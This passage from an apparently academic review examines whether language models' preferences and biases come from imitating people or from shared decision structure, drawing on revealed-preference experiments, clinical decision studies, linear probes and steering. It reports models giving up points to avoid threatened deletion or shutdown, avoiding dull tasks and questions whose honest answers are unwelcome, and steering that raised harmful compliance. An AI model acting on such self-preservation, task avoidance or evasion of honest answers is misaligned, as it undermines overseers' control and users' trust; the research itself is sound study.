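These results show that the rankings are stable from one conversation to the next. They are less informative about imitation, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions, and a network that predicted how people rate these entities would answer both the same way.

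The same rankings had little effect on the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named entity. Two models scored higher for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point; in one, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no significant relationship.

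The researchers also ran the models as agents, able to use a command line and search the web, on 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks. Each task came with one of the model's five favourite or five least favourite entities, and each combination ran five times. They found no significant difference in success rates between the two groups, but the test could only have detected a large one. It had 1,325 runs per group on the general tasks and 400 per group on the cybersecurity tasks. If the runs were independent and the models succeeded about half the time, the margins of error would be about 4 and 7 percentage points, too wide to detect an effect of the size found on the reading questions.

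Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training for helpfulness may suppress a model's preferences when a user needs help, though they could still appear in other settings. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from text that shape the model's answers but barely affect anything else it does. The imitation objection fits the second explanation.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

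In most of these studies, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out whichever task they chose. They argue that only a design like this measures revealed preference, and that the choices *Alignment Revisited* counted as revealed were hypothetical.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 40 words or 80. Three of the tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). When the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing, the models usually picked the short version more often for the tedious ones. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine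 models that always reasoned before answering.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. The researchers also built questions from what models write when they are free to write anything, mostly contemplative essays, and the models nearly always preferred these questions.

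These results best support the view that models' rankings guide what they do, because each choice determined the model's next piece of work. They also weaken the no-stakes version of the imitation objection, at least if having to do the work counts as a stake. Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not aim to train these preferences, since developers want models that will do dull work.

However, imitation easily explains tedium aversion, because people avoid dull work and complain about it in writing. The taste for contemplative questions is harder to assess. The study measured no human preferences and had no pretrained-only networks to compare, so it can't show whether the taste came from human writing or from post-training. Together with Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the study suggests that a model's rankings affect which work it picks more than how well it does the work it is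 given.

### Trade-offs that surveys rarely cover

One way to limit copying is to ask about things that matter only to AI systems. Few people have ever said how much computing capacity they would give up for an extra point in a game, so a model has few human answers to copy. Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, with its threats of shutdown and deletion, is a test of this kind.

The paper's abstract puts the share of coherent pairings at 10.4% (5 of 48), but its introduction puts it at 8.3% (4 of 48). In the detailed results, the model switched sharply at some threshold in four of the five coherent pairings. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up points gradually as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. The introduction appears to count only the sharp switches.

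Three of those four concerned deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as any threat of deletion appeared, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing it until the threat reached about 5 on the scale of 0 to 10. These choices could still come from stories about machines that fear being switched off.

The count of five probably understates how systematically the models responded. A response qualified only if the share of runs in which the model took its usual option moved in one direction across all 11 intensities. With 50 runs at each intensity, a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could reverse the order of two neighbouring results. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions became more severe, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed this response as weak because the shift was uneven.

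The 26 pairings with no trade-off are also ambiguous, because a model that always took the most points may just have been following instructions. To test whether models avoided shutdown only to keep scoring in later rounds, Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence saying that the round was the last. The models' choices did not match what a purely strategic player would do.

### Decisions about patients

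A model's choices may be consistent without matching what it says about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Given the details of a case, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill.

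The researchers then inferred which losses would explain the decisions. Diagnosing has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, and ruling out has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed illness. Deferring has a fixed loss. Suppose the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferral. A chooser who minimizes expected loss rules out the illness when p is 0.1 (an expected loss of 0.4), defers when p is 0.3 (0.5) and diagnoses when p is 0.6 (0.4). Working backwards, the researchers can estimate the relative losses from decisions at known probabilities, with some allowance for noise.

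The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the choice with the lowest expected cost, calculated from either the costs the models reported or the costs fitted to their decisions.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own estimate of p in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
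| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs had an advantage over the reported ones because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which made their choices easy to fit. Even so, the costs the models reported match their decisions badly, so a model's own account of its preferences is poor evidence of how it will decide.

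The last column is the closest these studies come to a framing effect in practical decisions. Each model had produced the added probability itself from the same clinical details, so the prompt contained no new facts about the patient. Yet the models became more decisive, as if deferral now carried a larger penalty. Their decisions changed because the same information came in a different form. This differs from the effect in the disease problem, which depends on gains and losses, and a model may simply weigh the consequences more easily when it has a number.

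Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved towards those costs, but often moved too little or too far. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in a quarter of the settings.

### The same choice inside different tasks

If rankings belong to the model, they should hold when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by giving five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same paired choices in different tasks. The models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, or with no task. The researchers fitted a scale for each task using 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven regions, sums of money, animal welfare and the model's own shutdown.

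The broad order of outcomes was similar across jobs, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The finer order was less stable, and on average 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two jobs. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The median is a fairer summary than the extremes because the ratios can become enormous when an outcome's utility is near zero.

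Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking changed with the setting. When writing a school essay, in six of the seven regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

Rewording the question mattered much less than changing the job. In a related test, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the job significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%). The results without a job were often among the most unusual, so that setting was not a neutral baseline.

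The prediction version of the imitation objection easily explains these shifts. Reddit users and schoolchildren would make different choices, so a network that predicted what such writers would say should change its answers with the job. But people also adapt what they write to their readers without changing what they want. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

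The size of the effect also depends on how close the options are in value. Saving a life ranked above receiving money in every setting, while options of similar value changed order. The disease problem and decoy experiments both use options that are about equally attractive, so framing and decoy effects arise where a model's ranking is least stable. We can therefore learn little about these effects from a stable ranking of very different outcomes.

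### Framing and decoys in an agent's actions

None of these studies was designed to test whether a framing or decoy effect carries over from a question into an agent's actions. But models' rankings predicted their other choices well and their effort badly, and a framing effect is a bias in choosing, so an agent that buys supplies might react to whether an offer describes a discount or a surcharge, even if its preferences never made it work harder. The traffic simulation described earlier is a partial example for decoys, since its agents chose roads over many rounds and adding an inferior road shifted their choices.

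A bias that carried over in this way would not refute the imitation objection, because a network that predicted what a human buyer would do would be swayed by the same offers. A bias that failed to carry over would be more informative, since it would suggest that the model reproduces how people behave in experiments without a general tendency to choose that way. Bose's tests hint at this, because gpt-oss-120B's framing effect nearly vanished in routine tasks. However, those tasks were still written questions, and the model never had to act on its answer.

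## Which experiments could tell imitation from shared decision structure?

At least four explanations of a model's framing or decoy effect remain possible. The model may repeat memorized answers from known experiments. It may predict how respondents would answer. It may infer extra information from the wording or the menu, as some readers take "200" to mean "at least 200". Or it may share people's decision structure. The table gives each explanation's predictions for five kinds of test. "Exact wording" means a prompt that rules out the extra information, for example with "exactly 200".

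| Explanation of the bias | New problems with unfamiliar goods | Own choice against predicted choice | Training text without human choices | Choices that cost the model something | Changes to internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of known experiments | Bias fades | Textbook answer to both questions | Bias vanishes | Bias vanishes in ordinary tasks | Bias depends on a state that marks the problem as a known experiment |
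| Prediction of respondents | Bias persists | Same bias in both, and the model's own choice follows reports about people | Bias vanishes | Bias ignores costs that only a model faces | Bias depends on a state that represents what people choose |
| Comprehension of wording | Bias persists until the wording is exact | Same bias in both until the wording is exact | Bias persists if the text still teaches ordinary usage | Bias shrinks as the cost grows, and vanishes with exact wording | Bias depends on how the network represents the quantity or the menu |
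| Shared decision structure | Bias persists with exact wording | Own bias can survive when the prediction changes | Bias can persist | Bias shrinks as the cost grows | Bias depends on a state that represents each option's value |

### New problems with unfamiliar goods

A bias that appears with an invented good is evidence against recall, because the good has no textbook answer. Tests with Bose's invented logistics story and Yechiam and Tarabeih's invented currencies have shown that some models' biases extend beyond famous problems. But tests with unfamiliar goods can't distinguish prediction from shared structure, because an accurate predictor would extend what it learned about beer to an invented product.

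Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave four families of models choices between two made-up profiles, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, with neither profile better on all four. In one theme the profiles were drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From 400 problems they estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute, and the weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on 100 other problems. When they replaced durability with packaging symmetry, the models almost never named packaging symmetry as the most important attribute.

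The models were therefore weighing attributes in a regular way, on problems they could not have memorised. But a network that predicted what a sensible doctor would pick would also give safety a steady weight, so the regularity is consistent with prediction too. Asking the models how they decided would not help much, because the attribute a model named as most important matched the most important one according to the fitted weights only 61.0% of the time.

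Exact wording separates comprehension from shared decision structure, as long as the rest of the problem stays the same. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that models acquire the bias along with the language, and it tested five of them on scenarios and then on a purely mathematical version with no natural language. Removing all the language changes too much for this purpose, because the words also set the reference point from which people count gains and losses. Both explanations therefore predict that the bias would disappear with the words. Adding "exactly" removes the ambiguity and keeps the reference point.

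### Training text without human choices

If developers could remove every human choice from the training text, a model trained on it could not show biases by recalling or predicting human choices. Arithmetic-GPT comes close to this condition because it was trained only on arithmetic, but it can't be tested on the disease problem, which is written in words.

With a full language model, it is hard to decide which training text to remove. Removing psychology papers and textbooks would test only whether the model is recalling published descriptions of a bias, because it could still learn to predict biased choices from product reviews, betting columns and novels. Removing every mention of a choice would leave text that is hardly a sample of human writing. A practical experiment would pretrain several copies of one network, removing more kinds of text each time, and compare each with a copy that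 had lost the same amount of text at random. This control is needed because a network trained on less text may lose the bias just by getting worse at answering questions.

Removing nearly all reports of choices from the training data would be more informative if the bias survived than if it disappeared. A surviving bias would be hard to explain as the model predicting respondents' answers. If the bias disappeared, the model might still share decision structure with people, because it might have needed those reports to learn how to weigh options.

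Developers can also train a model to choose according to a formula. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave an open model further training to instill chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices then matched the targets closely. This shows that a model's attitude to risk can come from something other than copied human choices. It doesn't show where the model's original risk aversion came from, because the model had already learned from human text.

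### Choices that cost the model something

An experiment can help to separate prediction from shared structure by adding a drawback to the biased option that matters to the model but not to the people it might be copying. Suppose the model has to do a dull task whenever it chooses that option. A model that only predicted what human shoppers pick would have no reason to change its answer, but one that weighed the options for itself should stop choosing the biased option once the task became dull enough.

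The second result would not rule out imitation, because copying in Yechiam and Tarabeih's currency experiments also weakened as it became more expensive. A bias that shrinks as the cost grows is therefore evidence only against pure prediction.

*Social Priors* (2026) reuses the design of Wang and colleagues, in which a model has to do the task it picks, and varies who benefits: a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. A decoy would be easy to add. For example, the model could choose between sorting 40 words, which is short and dull, and writing a 300-word story, which is long and creative. Sorting 80 words would be a decoy for the first task because it is just as dull and takes longer, though it is still shorter than writing the story. If adding the decoy made the model choose the 40-word task more often, the bias would lead it to give up a task it otherwise liked better.

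### A decoy problem with invented goods

Researchers can easily ask a model both for its own choice and for its prediction of other people's choices. Liu and colleagues did this for gambles, but no decoy study seems to have. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a study might work.

A marn is an imaginary tool with two scores from 0 to 100, reach and grip, and higher is better on both. Marn K has reach 70 and grip 40, and marn L has reach 40 and grip 70. The decoy, marn D, has reach 60 and grip 30, so K beats it on both scores, while L beats it only on grip. In the prompt, the model also reads that a computer drew all the marns at random and that every score is equally common. Without that information, a model could reasonably treat the options as a clue to what marns are usually like.

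One set of prompts asks "Which would you choose?" and another asks "Which would most people choose?", each with and without the decoy, marn D. The researchers use 50 kinds of invented goods and run each 20 times, which gives 1,000 answers per condition. They shuffle the labels and put the decoy next to K in half of the problems and next to L in the other half. If the runs were independent, the margin of error for a shift in the target's share would be about 4 percentage points.

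K and L need to be about equally attractive to the model, because otherwise a decoy's effect on its choices is hard to see. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and at the standard setting the odds of answering K rather than L are e raised to the difference between their scores. A difference of 0.2 gives K 55% of the choices between the two, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. If a decoy adds 0.4 to the difference, K's share rises to 65% in the first case but only to 97% in the second. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between financial assets and found that adding a plainly worse asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two, but this changed its choices only when it was close to indifferent.

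*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) varied the decoy candidates' qualifications and found the strongest effect when the target beat the decoy on all of them. GPT-4 showed no effect for mechanical engineers in the initial experiment, so a study that tests only one decoy could miss a real effect.

The next table gives four possible results for the marns. The two explanations, prediction of respondents and shared structure, start with equal probabilities. The probabilities in the third and fourth columns are guesses, and each column adds up to 1.

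| Target's share, own choice | Target's share, "most people" | Chance under prediction | Chance under shared structure | Probability of shared structure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 62% | 50% to 90% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 50% to 62% | 50% to 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 50% to 50% | 50% to 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Even a perfect predictor can show effects of different sizes on the two questions. If 62% of people would choose the target, "the target" is always the right answer to what most people would choose, so the share giving that answer should approach 100%. The relevant result is whether both shares move.

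If the model's own choices and its predictions of people's choices both shift, the result doesn't settle the question. A model that reports its predictions of people would produce this pattern, but so might one that decides as people do and predicts others by consulting its own choice. If the model shows the effect but doesn't expect it of people, shared structure becomes much more likely, because a model reporting its prediction would have shown no effect. The increase might be smaller than 0.86 suggests, because a network could have absorbed the human pattern from text without connecting it to an explicit question about "most people", which may instead call up a textbook picture of rational shoppers.

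If the decoy changes only the model's prediction, the model knows about the decoy effect but doesn't show it, so its choices contain no human-like bias to explain. If the decoy changes neither the prediction nor the choice, recall becomes a more plausible source of any decoy effect the model shows with beer or smartphones, though the bare scores may also fail to produce the effect.

If both shares moved, the researchers could add a sentence to the prompt saying that buyers of marns turn away from whichever one resembles the third. The model's prediction should then reverse. If its own choice still moved towards the target, with a chance of, say, 0.5 under shared structure and 0.1 under prediction, the probability of shared structure would rise from 0.42 to 0.78. If its own choice reversed as well, the probability would fall only to 0.28. That reversal would have a chance of 0.9 under prediction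 but also 0.5 under shared structure, because people follow each other's choices too, especially when they know nothing about the product.

### Linear probes and steering

Behavioural tests like this one can't show how a network arrived at an answer. In open models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can record the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a token.

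A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and researchers choose the weights that best predict the property. For example, a probe with weights 2 and −1 would score the activations (3, 1) at 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and the activations (1, 4) at 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. Real networks have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

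The probe's weights also define a direction, and steering moves the activations along it while the network runs. Adding (2, −1) to (1, 4) gives (3, 3), which the probe scores at 3 instead of −2. If the network's answers change accordingly, the direction affects them. A probe alone can't show this, because a network may contain information it never uses.

### A preference vector in two open models

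Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a direction in Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including everyday chatbot requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful material. The models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, and Gilg and colleagues used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a scale of utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activations around the end of the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

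On tasks left out of the fitting, the probe's predictions correlated 0.87 with the utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When a whole topic was left out, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on another program's summary of each task's text did worse, so the vector seems to hold more than a description of the task.

The best evidence for this comes from changing the character while keeping the task the same. On Gemma, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below their harmless versions under the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them when the prompt described a character who takes pleasure in cruelty. The probe on text summaries rated the harmful tasks lower in both cases. On Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under the cruel character but did not reverse.

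Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracting it from those describing the other. As they went from strong negative to strong positive steering, the share of runs in which Gemma chose the boosted task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Strengthening the vector throughout the text also changed behaviour outside these choices, raising Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

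Steering swung choices by only 6 percentage points on Qwen, compared with 94 on Gemma, though the Qwen pilot had only ten pairs of tasks. So there is strong evidence of a vector that controls choice in Gemma, but in Qwen there is strong evidence only of a vector that predicts choice.

Even in Gemma, choices don't depend on the vector alone. When the researchers removed it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. They suggest that the computation is spread over many directions, so removing this one changes few choices.

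### Is the vector shared across characters?

According to the character version of the imitation objection, each character might have its own preferences, with no underlying structure in common. Gilg and colleagues tested this on Gemma by giving it six characters in the prompt, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and a cruel character, and applying the probe trained on the assistant to each one.

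The cruel character's utilities correlated −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have predicted them slightly worse than chance. The probe's predictions correlated +0.24 with them, which is weak, but the same improvement appeared for every pairing of characters. Steering with the assistant's vector also worked on all six characters, raising the share of choices that went to the boosted task from about 5% to about 95%. It could make the cruel character choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow the prompt's description.

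The representation of preferences is only partly shared across characters. When a probe trained on one character was applied to another, its predictions resembled the first character's preferences more than the second's. And when Gilg and colleagues gave Qwen a sadistic character through further training instead of a prompt, the probes for that character and for the assistant could barely predict each other's preferences (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists an abstract for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that calls the representation "largely shared across personas". The current version of the paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the evidence better.

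### Could the same vector predict someone else's choice?

The steering results partly answer the imitation objection. If Gemma picked tasks by recalling what people say about them, we would not expect one steering direction to raise or lower the appeal of whichever task it was applied to. Something in the network represents how favourable each task is for the character Gemma is playing, and changing it changes the choice. A representational account of preference requires roughly this kind of state.

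But a network that predicts people also needs to work out what they like. To guess whether Maria will choose the opera or the football match, it could represent how good each would be for her and name the better one. The vector might measure how much any given person would like something, with the assistant as just one of the people whose choices the network predicts. The results with characters support this reading, since the vector tracked the tastes of a mathematician and a sadist as well as the assistant's.

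A direct test would be to steer with the vector while asking Gemma which task Maria, or most people, would choose. Gilg and colleagues don't report this experiment. If steering moved these predictions as much as Gemma's own choices, the network would be using one valuation for both. If it moved only Gemma's own choices, the vector would be more specific to whoever is speaking.

The first result would be a problem for the objection as well as for its critics. People also use their own reactions to predict other people's. Someone might recommend a film because she enjoyed it, and we wouldn't conclude that she has no taste in films. If a model used the same valuation to make its own choices and to predict people's, "it prefers this" and "it predicts that people prefer this" would partly describe the same process, whereas the objection requires them to be competing explanations.

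### Risk and framing inside the network

A vector for liking tasks is weak evidence about how a model treats gains and losses. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, who also developed Arithmetic-GPT, later looked for a vector for risk in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025). They had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a new random one and asked again, repeating this 3,000 times. Gambles that the model preferred appeared more often in the resulting sequence, so they could estimate its attitude to risk from how often each gamble appeared. They then fitted a vector that linked these estimates to the model's activations.

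Adding this vector, which was derived from the model's own choices, made the model take more risks on a set of classic choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. Subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector built by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect.

The set included choices between losses as well as gains, and the vector made risky choices more likely overall, so it looks like a general appetite for risk. That can't produce the reversal in the disease problem by itself, because the reversal requires a low appetite for risk when the wording is about gains and a high one when it is about losses.

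Another study shows that the choice of direction matters. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B play a slot machine on which players lose 10% of each bet on average. A probe could partly predict from the activations how aggressively a model would bet, but steering along the probe's direction did not change the bets. Adding a direction built from the difference between the model's bold and cautious rounds raised the share of its money that the model bet. Removing that direction lowered the share by about 4 percentage points in Gemma and 5 in Llama.

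Lee and colleagues also ran a small test of imitation, in which they showed closed models an example game where the player kept raising the stakes. Bankruptcies rose in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, and they conclude that imitation explains little of the extra risk-taking. But the test only covers copying from the prompt, and a model that had learned the habit in pretraining wouldn't need an example.

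Some decisions don't depend on a single activation direction. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) studied a model's choices between points and described pain or pleasure using activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. Patching the output of all the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) in one layer shifted the margin between two answers by 0.188, while the two heads with the clearest individual effects shifted it by only 0.063 each. Small, scattered effects like these are harder to interpret as a state that represents value than a single direction is.

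Work on the biases themselves is less advanced. *CogBias* trained probes to distinguish prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged it, and the probes were 97.8% accurate. Steering along the resulting directions in two open models reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, the paired prompts differed in their wording, such as in whether they said that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators", so the probes may have detected the advice instead of the bias. The paper covers biases such as anchoring, sunk cost and the order of options, but not gain and loss wording.

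No study seems to have looked inside a network for the framing effect, though the tools exist. Researchers could fit a value probe to a model's choices between plain gambles and sure amounts, then read the probe while the model processes the disease problem. If the shared-structure account is right, the sure program should score above the gamble under the lives-saved wording and below it under the deaths wording, even with "exactly" in the text. Steering the two scores to equality should then remove the reversal in the model's choices.

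The researchers would need to repeat the steering while asking the model what most people would choose. If the model stopped reversing its own choice but still said that most people would reverse theirs, its bias would depend on how it values the programs, while its prediction would depend on something else. If the model reversed its choice even though the scores never differed between the wordings, the valuation would not be the cause, and prediction of respondents would be a much better explanation.
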